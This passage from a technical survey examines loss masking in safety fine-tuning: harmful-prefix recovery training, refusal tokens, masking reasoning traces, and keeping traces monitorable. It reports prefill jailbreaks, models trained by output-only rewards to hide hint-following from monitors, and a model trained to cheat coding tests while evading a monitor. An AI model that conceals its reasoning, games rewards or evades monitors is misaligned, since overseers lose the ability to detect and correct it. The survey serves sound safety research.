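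The researchers then started the base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a phrase, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on the wording. For the base Gemma model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows an apology and a refusal, so a model can pass ordinary safety tests after training that teaches it only the opening phrase.

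Qi and colleagues tested whether the chat models had taken this shortcut by feeding harmful answers to each chat model and its base model and comparing their predictions at every token. They measured the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The gap was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They also gave the chat models the opening of a harmful answer, and the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

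The rule for multiplying probabilities shows why a model can seem safe and still behave this way. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. Then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can eliminate harmful replies by bringing the probability of a harmful opening to zero, even if the model would always continue after such an opening. Ordinary refusal data doesn't make the model less likely to continue, because people who write example replies don't begin to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because the model trains on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to be penalised.

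Changing the weights within an ordinary refusal cannot close this gap. Every token of the refusal already has weight 1, but none of them follows harmful text. A higher weight on the later tokens would only train the model more strongly to continue a refusal it has already begun.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient to explain why training concentrates on early tokens. If the model gives the right token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is p − 1. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest fairly well, so p is higher and the gradient is smaller. The paper proves that if every late token has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predicted probabilities at those positions stays below C√(2ε), where C limits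 how strongly the parameters affect the logits.

Their measurements fit this assumption only loosely. In base Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5, which makes the derivative about −0.5. The model should therefore still learn something from later refusal tokens. The theory explains why early tokens dominate but probably overstates how much they do. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds strong gradients at early positions and weaker ones later, and attributes part of the difference to the longer chains of dependency behind later tokens.

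The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and does not show that safety training changes only a model's style. But models other than those Qi and colleagues studied have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

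### Masking a harmful opening and scoring the recovery

Qi and colleagues address this by adding the missing context to the training data. Each of their recovery examples contains a harmful request, a harmful prefix (the opening of a harmful reply) and a refusal that interrupts it. The prefix appears as the start of the model's own reply, but the loss covers only the refusal.

| Part of the example | Weight | Role in training |
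|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0 | Context |
| Harmful prefix, 0 to 100 tokens | 0 | Context to recover from |
| Refusal | 1 | Target |

With r for the refusal and k for the length of the prefix, the safety loss is

L = − log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

The researchers set k to 0 in half the cases, so that the model kept training on ordinary refusals, and drew it uniformly from 1 to 100 in the rest. The switch from prefix to refusal is abrupt, often in the middle of a thought. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, along with ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. The safety loss had a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary loss 0.8. Because they averaged the loss over each dataset separately, the influence of the refusals did not depend on how many there were, unlike in the batch above.

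They measured the result by attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model improved most against the attack that most resembles the training data. It also resisted the other two attacks better, although nothing in its training imitated them. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

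Part of this gain could have come from training on 256 more refusals of any kind. Lyu and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B Chat further on the same harmful requests and refusals, once without prefixes and once with 50-token harmful prefixes. When they supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 75.3% for the model trained without prefixes and 3.8% for the model trained with them. The refusals were the same, so the difference came from the context in which the model learned to write them.

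The model trained on recovery data also lost less of its safety when Qi and colleagues later fine-tuned it on harmless data. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, so they proposed a separate training objective that limits how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response.

Masking the prefix avoids training the model to write harmful text. Qi and colleagues' distribution of k gives an average prefix of about 25 tokens, so adding prefixes to the 50 refusals in the batch above would add about 1,260 harmful tokens to the 1,000 refusal tokens. If the loss included both, more than half of the scored tokens in the safety examples would be harmful, and the model might learn to begin a harmful answer and apologise afterwards. Developers can apply the same mask to flawed reasoning instead of a flawed answer, as the next section discusses.

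### Training a refusal at every position

A recovery example contains only one switch from harmful text to a refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) introduces Decoupled Refusal Training, which adds a switch at every token of the harmful answer. Its loss has two parts:

L = − log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The first part is the recovery loss, with k drawn at random between zero and the full length of the harmful answer. The second part is a sum over every token of the harmful answer. At each position, the model is given the harmful text so far, and the training target is "sorry" instead of the next harmful token.

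This method replaces the harmful labels, whereas a loss mask would only exclude them. The full harmful answer stays in the model's input, but no harmful token is ever a target. The method also gives the safety examples more weight in the loss. If each of the 50 harmful requests in the batch came with a 200-token harmful answer, the second part would add 10,000 targets and raise the safety examples' share of the scored tokens from 0.2% to about 2.3%.

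The researchers trained base models on 60,000 helpful examples and 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful reply. The comparison models had ordinary refusal training with 6,000 safety examples, to make up for the second reply. The researchers then ran six kinds of attack and judged the replies by hand. On LLaMA3-70B, the average attack success rate was 70.6% with ordinary refusal training and 8.8% with the new method. The average score on three tests of helpfulness barely moved, from 81.9 to 81.4. For a Mistral model of 8×7B parameters, the rates over all six attacks average 77.1% and 12.6%. (The paper's own summary gives 79.1% and 8.7%, averages that leave out the hardest attack for the new method to stop on that model after one other.)

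The effects of the two parts of the loss differ most clearly on the omitted attack, which disguises a harmful request as a code-completion task. The researchers tested each part alone on LLaMA3-70B.

| Training | Average over six attacks | Code-completion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 70.6% | 86.0% |
| With masked harmful prefixes | 47.3% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 14.6% | 28.0% |
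| With both | 8.8% | 21.5% |

Masked prefixes alone did not reduce the success of the code attack, while the "sorry" targets cut it by two thirds. The presence of harmful answers in the data does not explain the difference, because DPO used the same safe and harmful replies and did not help against this attack either. But the "sorry" version also has far more safety targets than the prefix version, so the comparison does not show whether the number of targets or their position matters.

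The paper does not test the mask separately from the data, because every variant in the table leaves harmful tokens out of the targets. The stated reason for the mask is to avoid teaching the model to write harmful content first and safe content second. One result suggests that the trained model did not learn this habit, since its refusals almost always came before any harmful step. But without a run that scores the harmful prefix, we can't tell how much of that is due to the mask. Qi and colleagues' main comparison, between the original model and the one trained on recovery data, doesn't show this either.

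The method raised the rate of needless refusals from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers measured the drop in refusals on the remaining XSTest prompts, which resemble the added ones, so the added examples may help less with other borderline questions.

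### How far the recovery extends

Recovery training helps most in situations close to those in the data. Lyu and colleagues trained a model on 50-token harmful prefixes, then tested it on longer ones and on refusals with harmful text placed partway through. They trained another model on refusals with harmful text inserted at varying points. For each example, they tried 32 positions and used the one where the current model most favoured continuing the harmful text. The loss still covered only the recovery.

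| Training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 partway through | 100 partway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from inserted text | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training a model to recover from harmful text at the start of a response partly protected it against insertions, cutting their success rate by more than half. Training on insertions made the model much safer against them, and about as safe as the first model against harmful openings. Neither model resisted 100-token openings well, which were twice as long as the harmful text in its training data. Developers using this method should therefore vary both the length and the position of the masked harmful text.

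Zhang, Estornell and colleagues extended the test to 500 harmful tokens. Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the original refused at most 1.3% of the time. They counted a refusal only if certain phrases appeared within the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some. The recovery-trained model did not refuse needlessly more often on XSTest, where its rate was 12.8%, compared with 14.0% for the original.

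The same researchers found that much of the information needed to refuse was available at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When they inserted this marker again partway through a harmful reply, many models stopped and refused. A simple classifier using the model's hidden states at the inserted marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. It did consistently worse using the hidden states at the last token the model had written.

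The researchers attribute this to refusal training's repeated use of this marker. That fits the earlier point that a model predicts the first word of its reply from the end of the marker. A token with weight 0 can therefore come to hold much of what refusal training teaches. The researchers did not vary the mask, so their explanation is untested.

### The refusal sentence and the explanation

Many refusals consist of a stock sentence, such as an apology and a statement that the model cannot help, followed by an explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested what models learn from each part by fine-tuning four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Its harmless requests contain words that make them look harmful, and its harmful requests come from the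 MaliciousInstruct test.

| Refusals in the training data | Harmless requests answered (Llama / Mistral) | Harmful requests answered (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 40% / 52% | 2% / 0% |
| Explanation, then stock sentence | 56% / 60% | 4% / 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 46% / 55% | 2% / 1% |
| Explanation only | 65% / 76% | 6% / 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 75% / 84% | 5% / 8% |

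Models trained without the stock sentence answered many more harmless requests, but also a few more harmful ones. How many more harmful requests they answered depends on the judge. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies, models trained on explanations alone and on the combined form differed by at most three percentage points on harmful requests. On four tests that include jailbreaks, the Llama model trained on explanations alone complied 20% of the time, compared with 21% for the combined form and 25% for the stock sentence alone. For Mistral, the figures were 15%, 16% and 27%.

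Length does not explain the effect, because when Kim and Kim cut the explanations to one sentence, about as long as the stock refusal, the models still answered substantially more harmless requests than those trained on the stock refusal. A fixed opening seems to be part of the problem, whatever its wording. When every explanation began with the same polite thanks, the Llama model answered only 45% of the harmless requests. When trained on 15 different refusal sentences instead of one, it answered 55%, more than with the single sentence but less than the 65% with explanations alone.

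A likely reason is that the model easily learns to associate a repeated opening with alarming words. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock sentence only to replies to requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". This model answered 72% of harmless requests containing that word, compared with 88% for the model trained on explanations alone. The effect was weaker for some other words, and each word was tested with only 50 questions.

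These experiments changed the data and kept the mask fixed, but one of them comes close to testing a mask. If a developer keeps the full refusal but scores only its stock sentence, the explanation comes after every scored token and cannot affect the loss. The training signal is then the same as with the stock sentence alone, except for the token that ends the turn. Training on the stock sentence alone gave the worst results on the jailbreak tests, which is a reason to keep the explanation in the loss.

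A developer who wants refusals without the stock apology should delete it from the data rather than mask it. The reverse mask trains the model only on the explanation, so the model learns to write the explanation after an apology that it has not learned to produce. The model also gets no direct training in how to begin the reply, because the last prompt position predicts the first token of the apology, which is masked.

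A loss can also cover only some vocabulary tokens, instead of only some positions. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trained models on their own replies to 100 harmful prompts. The teacher was a copy of each model, altered internally so that it always refused. At every position, the loss compared the two models' probabilities for only the 50 vocabulary tokens that the teacher favoured most consistently. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and the average score on general tests stayed at about 69. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate barely changed, from 3.75% to 3.54%. The tests used harmful requests but did not start the models' replies with harmful text, so they do not show whether the training helped the models refuse after a harmful opening.

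### A separate token for the decision

If the first token of a reply largely decides whether the model refuses, a developer can give that decision its own token. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adds a special token to the start of each training reply, marking it as either a refusal or an answer. This token has a loss weight of 1, so the model learns to predict it before writing anything else. The developer can then have the model refuse whenever the refusal token's probability exceeds a threshold T, and can adjust T to change the refusal rate without retraining.

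The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on a dataset where safety is only one of five reasons to refuse. Others include questions that are incomplete or impossible to answer. The token raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and needless refusals, from 0.918 to 0.940. It cut needless refusals on borderline questions from 18.2% to 13.3%. Safety refusals, already at 99.2%, rose to 99.5%. The token did not always determine whether the model refused. When the model chose the answer token, a judge still classed 46 of its 323 replies as refusals.

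This design concentrates the decision at the start, and the experiments did not test whether the model could recover from a harmful opening. Jain and colleagues note that a user who could insert the answer token might bypass the refusal, so an application has to prevent that. *ShallowDefend* (2026) puts an assessment of the user's intent before the decision token, which gives the model more to base its decision on. Training then changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, but has little effect on the text that follows. This suggests that a developer would still need recovery examples for harm that begins later in the reply.

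Jain and colleagues also showed that refusals can easily spread to questions a model should answer. They trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. Without similar answerable questions in the data, its refusal rate on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from about 0% to about 15%. Adding one answerable question for every refusal prevented the rise. In the batch of 1,000 examples, the same ratio would mean including 50 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, each with a helpful answer in the loss.

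## Whether to train on the model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes a trace before its reply, so a safety example for such a model can include the working that leads to a refusal as well as the refusal itself. Let x be the prompt, z the trace and y the answer. Scoring everything the model writes trains both terms on the right:

log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)

Masking the trace leaves only the second term. A developer can also compute the loss on only the part of a trace that corrects an earlier mistake, or train on an example with no trace.

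| What the loss covers | What it rewards | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | Reasoning as the example does, then giving its answer | The model copies flaws in the reasoning |
| Answer only | Giving the right answer after a supplied trace | In use, the model writes a different trace |
| A correction and the answer | Recovering from flawed reasoning | The model still begins with the flawed reasoning |
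| An answer with no trace | Answering at once | The model stops reasoning |

The weakness of answer-only scoring is easiest to see in an example. Suppose the supplied trace ends by judging a request dangerous, and the loss covers only the refusal that follows. The model learns to refuse after reaching that judgement. If its own trace decides instead that the user is probably a student, the training has taught it little about what to do next. (Unlearning has a related problem, because facts that a model no longer gives in its answers can survive in its traces.)

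### Masking unsafe reasoning and scoring the correction

Reasoning models often recognise that a request is harmful and then produce reasoning that justifies answering it. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-jailbreak and reports that it caused nearly 80% of the unsafe answers analysed. In over 55% of self-jailbreaks, the model reasoned that adding a warning would be enough. In most of the others, it reinterpreted the request as innocent.

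Their training framework, Chain-of-Guardrail, repairs such traces in one of two ways. The first rewrites the unsafe part of the trace and computes the loss on the whole result. The second keeps the original trace, then adds a self-check that finds the error and a safe answer. In the second method, the loss covers only the self-check and the answer, so the unsafe reasoning serves as context, like the masked harmful prefixes in the previous section.

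Mao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the self-check data with and without the mask, a comparison that the studies of harmful prefixes lacked. In the table, lower scores are safer. Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, WildJailbreak contains disguised ones, and PAIR is an attack that rewrites a request until the model complies.

| Qwen3-8B | Sorry-Bench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | PAIR |
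|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 45.45% | 13.62% | 38.80% | 81.71% |
| Self-check added, whole trace scored | 23.64% | 5.37% | 22.40% | 59.76% |
| Self-check added, original trace masked | 16.14% | 1.45% | 8.00% | 26.83% |
| Trace rewritten, whole trace scored | 13.18% | 1.89% | 9.20% | 28.05% |

The mask mattered most against jailbreaks. Without it, the model achieved about 74% of the masked model's improvement on Sorry-Bench, but only 53% on WildJailbreak and 40% on PAIR. The unsafe traces came from Qwen3-8B itself, so training on them probably reinforced existing behavior more than it taught new behavior. That would explain why the unmasked version was still safer than the original model.

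The last row shows that safety training can include a whole trace in the loss when its reasoning is sound. Rewriting did about as well as masking on the 8B model and better on Qwen3-32B, where the average attack success rate was 6.13% with rewriting and 9.88% with masking. Developers therefore need the mask if they keep unsafe reasoning in the data, but may not need it if they can produce good rewritten traces.

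Mao and colleagues ran this test on one model of 8 billion parameters and report no error bars or results for separate training seeds. The masked version kept nearly all of the original model's reasoning ability, averaging 80.78 on four benchmarks compared with 81.28. However, they report no reasoning scores for the unmasked version, so we can't tell whether the mask preserved that ability.

If the training program averaged the loss per token, removing the mask may also have reduced the self-check's share of the loss. Giving the self-check extra weight in the unmasked run would show how much of the damage came from this reduction. Even so, the gap on PAIR is 33 percentage points, which makes this the best direct evidence so far that masking unsafe text improves safety.

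In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of mask in a repeated cycle. They give a model a harmful request, a set of safety rules and the beginning of a flawed trace, taken from the model's own answer without the rules. The model continues the trace, and if it fails to refuse, they add a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning may be flawed. A separate safety classifier filters the results, and the loss excludes the flawed beginning. The training input omits the rules and hints, so the model has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them. The fine-tuned model then generates the data for the next round, but each round of training starts from the original model.

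After two rounds, the share of harmless replies across six jailbreak tests rose from 21.88% to 93.56% for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and from 20.83% to 94.15% for Qwen3-14B. Ordinary SFT on reasoning generated with the same rules reached 81.11% and 87.39%. The methods also differ in their use of flawed beginnings, hints and repeated rounds, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the mask.

Wu and colleagues also tested ZeroThink, a method that removes the model's reasoning. With ZeroThink, Qwen3-14B gave harmless replies to 98.03% of plain harmful requests but to only 25.00% of the jailbreaks. A model that refuses without reasoning can therefore look safe on simple tests and still fail on most jailbreaks.

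### Training on examples without a trace

Most instruction data and most refusal data written for ordinary chat models have no reasoning traces. A developer who trains a reasoning model on such data can leave out the reasoning block or include an empty one (an opening tag followed immediately by a closing tag). If the loss covers the empty block, every example trains the model to close the block without writing anything. Leaving out the block trains the model to begin its answer where the trace would have been.

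In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how often models stop reasoning as a result. They fine-tuned four models for three epochs on 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers included short explanations but no traces. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. The table gives the share of responses with a valid trace on 256 new chemistry questions, averaged over two training seeds.

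| Training | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-7B | Llama-R1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73% | 73% | 57% | 84% |
| No reasoning block | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Empty block, scored | 0% | 0% | 71% | 62% |
| Empty block, masked | 81% | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| Empty block and prompt, masked | 83% | 82% | 54% | 71% |
| Trace from a teacher model, scored | 99% | 98% | 98% | 24% |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B produced no valid traces after fine-tuning with loss on the empty block, but when the block was masked, they produced more than before fine-tuning. Masking the block means the model isn't trained on whether to reason, so it largely keeps its earlier habit. The closing tag stays in the context, and the model learns to write the answer after it.

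Testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. When the empty block was scored, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry rose from 28.9% to 54.1%, even as its share of valid traces fell to about 10% by step 400 of 2,000 and to zero by step 700. Masking the block preserved the traces, but the model learned somewhat less about the new task, with accuracy reaching only 42.8%, or 45.1% when the prompt was masked as well.

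The damage can spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-8B's share of valid traces fell from 98.4% to 60.2% when the loss included the empty block, and its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 79.5%. When it wrote a valid trace, it was still right 98.4% of the time. With the block masked, 99.8% of traces were valid and accuracy was 96.5%.

Masking the empty block did not help every model. Llama-R1-8B kept more valid chemistry traces when the loss included the empty block than when it was masked. On GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B wrote valid traces 80% of the time when the loss included the block, 69% when the block was masked, and 53% when the prompt was masked too. Olmo mainly failed by leaving traces unfinished, often ending the response before closing the block, and masking an empty block does not train a model to finish its reasoning. Teacher traces made this problem worse for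 Olmo, although they worked very well for the other three models.

Twist and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on maths and code, with one seed each. Collapse was often worst on questions in the same subject as the training data. If refusal data works the same way, a model might keep reasoning about ordinary questions but stop reasoning about harmful ones, where a record of its reasoning would be most useful. None of these experiments used safety data, so a developer would need to count valid traces on harmful requests separately.

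### Scoring the explanation but not the answer

In a capability experiment, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026, *Post-Reasoning*) reversed the usual order by training models to give an answer first and justify it afterwards. They used about 3,500 maths problems, with justifications each model had written itself. One version of the training masked the answer and scored only the justification, while another scored both. Both versions used the same data, settings and three training seeds.

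| Model | Test | Untrained | Both scored | Answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | AMC 10 | 10.79% | 9.75% | 10.86% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | GPQA | 42.92% | 40.90% | 42.87% |
| Ministral-3 14B | AMC 10 | 15.51% | 14.51% | 16.01% |
| Ministral-3 14B | GPQA | 39.78% | 35.51% | 39.68% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | AMC 10 | 33.03% | 32.01% | 33.15% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | GPQA | 49.21% | 48.09% | 49.36% |

AMC 10 is a maths competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The untrained models were given the same instruction to answer first and then justify the answer. Masking the answer gave higher accuracy than training on both the answer and the justification in all six rows, and in three other comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The gains across these nine comparisons ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 points.

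However, the masked models scored within half a point of the untrained ones in all nine comparisons, while the models trained on both parts always scored lower than the untrained ones. In these tests, the mask mainly prevented damage from training on the answers. A likely cause is that the loss pushed models to answer hard problems without any working, which encourages guessing or memorising.

Masking the answer lost little because these models could already give one in the required form. A model that does not yet refuse still has to learn to, so this result does not mean that a developer should mask refusals and score only their explanations. Kim and Kim's results suggest that such a model should learn the explanation too.

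### Why an unscored trace can still change

In SFT, the loss on the answer can change the traces a model writes even when the trace is masked, because the same parameters produce the trace and the answer. Similarly, completion-only loss can shift the probability of a masked prompt.

Reinforcement learning adds another route. Developers often say that they train only on outputs when they mean that the reward function reads only the answer. The trace can still be part of what the model trains on. If R(y) is the reward for answer y, the gradient of the expected reward is

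∇ E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) · ( ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z) ) ]

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of traces that lead to high-scoring answers, even though the traces are not an input to the reward function. Suppose a model cheats on a task and loses reward whenever it admits this in its answer. An admission in the trace makes an admission in the answer more likely, so training favours traces that leave out the admission.

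A developer can remove the first term of this gradient by masking the trace tokens. But that would also remove the direct signal about which reasoning works, and the purpose of the training is usually to improve the reasoning. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the shared weights could put some pressure on traces even if the trace tokens are masked.

### Whether training on outputs makes traces less informative

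Developers care about this because they use monitors, which are people or models that read traces for signs of bad behaviour, and monitors can catch only what the traces reveal.

Some experiments show that output-only rewards can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice tasks with leaked hints, such as an incorrect grader's scores. The models were told to ignore the hints but earned reward for following them. After each reasoning trace, they wrote a summary, and they lost reward if it revealed that they had followed the hints. The penalty never applied to the trace. In the clearest runs, the models followed the hints more often as training went on but mentioned them less in their traces. The same pattern appeared on tasks left out of training, including one where users held dangerous medical beliefs.

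These results show that hiding can happen but give little idea of how common it is. The researchers published graphs of the clearest of four runs, and the models did not need to reason to follow the hints. Hiding should be harder when the model has to work out its bad behaviour step by step in the trace.

The evidence is mixed when the reward only checks whether an answer is correct. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that training with such a reward can make traces easier to monitor, but the gains depend strongly on the training data. The gains came with more attention to the prompt and more concentrated predictions, not with answers that depended more on the trace. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that faithfulness, meaning how well a trace reflects the computation behind the answer, rises and then levels off. *Why2Speak*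 (2026) reports little change from an accuracy-only reward. Its three training runs with that reward differed from one another more than runs with different rewards did, so studies with a single run may be reporting chance differences.

Other studies found that training on correct answers made reasoning traces worse or did not reliably improve them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models used their traces to reach an answer and whether the traces were sufficient to reach it. It found that this training could raise accuracy without improving either. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, such training often lowered the share of responses with a correct trace that matched the answer.

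The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. A trace that mentions a misleading hint can help a monitor even if the trace didn't cause the answer. It also matters whether the reward gives the model a reason to hide anything. A reward for correct maths answers doesn't penalise an honest trace, but a reward for an innocent-looking summary indirectly penalises one. Safety training is closer to the second case because it often rewards how a reply looks to a judge.

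In 2025, the reasoning traces of several frontier models were still informative by default. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rated traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The models scored high on both. Emmons and colleagues caution that these ratings do not test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

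Developers can also fail to keep traces away from the reward function. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A loss mask would not reveal such an error, because it controls which tokens the model is trained on, not which text the reward function receives.

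### Training traces to stay informative

Instead of leaving the trace alone, a developer can train it to reveal more about the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this with a reward based on mutual information, which here measures how much reading the trace helps to predict the output. The program samples n traces and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for trace zᵢ and its output oᵢ is

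rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero. If it is likely only after its own trace, the reward is close to its maximum, (log n)/|oᵢ|. The method ignores differences among the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the rest.

A model could raise the mutual-information reward by learning a private code that links traces to outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes to the outputs that the model produces after a given trace. They use a separate gradient mask for each objective, so the reward applies only to the trace tokens and the penalty only to the output tokens.

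They tested the method on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it from a monitor.

| Model | Solutions that cheated | Cheating caught by the monitor | False alarms | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Mutual-information reward only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |

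The full method made cheating rarer and easier to catch, but the monitor still missed most of it. The comparison shows what the penalty adds but does not test the separate masks. The reward also has a limitation, which *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives: a trace can carry more information about the output as a whole without revealing more about the particular behaviour a monitor is meant to detect.

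The method also repaired some of the damage from training for shorter traces. Anwar and colleagues first rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for reaching correct answers with less reasoning. Its average score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the new reward recovered 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

Supervised training can improve traces too. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) privately instructed a copy of each model to explain how a hint, an extra fact or pressure in the prompt had affected its answer. They then trained the original model, which did not see this instruction, on the copy's responses, with loss on both the trace and the answer. In a second version, the model wrote its own responses, and the instructed copy's predictions were the targets for the trace tokens only. Both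 methods generally made traces easier to monitor, but they differ in more than their masks.

Some of the measured gains may not be real. A model that follows a hint might have given the same answer without it, so researchers can only put upper and lower bounds on a monitor's success rate for answers the hint caused. For Qwen3.5-4B on logic questions with suggested answers, training on trace tokens raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22 points.

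## Masking instructions and tags that mark bad behaviour

The masks in the last two sections keep harmful text out of the loss. A developer sometimes has to leave such text in because it also teaches something useful, as when insecure code teaches programming. One remedy is to add a signal, either an instruction to behave badly or a tag that marks the bad behaviour. The model should learn to condition on the signal, which means behaving differently when the signal is in its context, but it doesn't need to learn to produce it.

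Suppose every example in a training set has the instruction "Give reckless financial advice" (s), a question about saving money (x), and advice to buy obscure cryptocurrencies (y). The questions always have weight 0, but the developer can treat the instruction in three ways.

If the developer masks the instruction, the loss is −log p(y | s, x). This trains the model to give reckless advice when told to.

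If the developer includes the instruction s in the loss, the loss is −log p(s) − log p(y | s, x), so the model also learns to write the instruction. In a chat, the application supplies the system message, so this may have no visible effect. It matters more if the instruction or tag can appear in text the model writes, such as a reasoning trace, because the model could then trigger its own bad behaviour.

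If the developer deletes the instruction before training, the loss is −log p(y | x), and the model learns to give reckless advice to anyone who asks about savings. The bad behaviour may also spread to other subjects, because fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly, for example by expressing hostility to humans.

Keeping the instruction also means that training changes the model less, because the instruction already makes the bad reply more likely. Suppose the model gives the word "crypto" a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.60 with it. The loss on that word is 3.9 without the instruction and 0.5 with it, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the word's logit shrinks in magnitude from −0.98 to −0.40.

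### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses this effect. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves it out afterwards. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers to maths problems written in capitalised Spanish. When the training examples included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model later answered in capitalised English 75% of the time under a neutral system message that asked for concise replies. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. Trained without either instruction, it learned both habits. When the neutral message was "You are a helpful assistant", the model trained with the Spanish instruction answered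 in capitalised English only 35% of the time.

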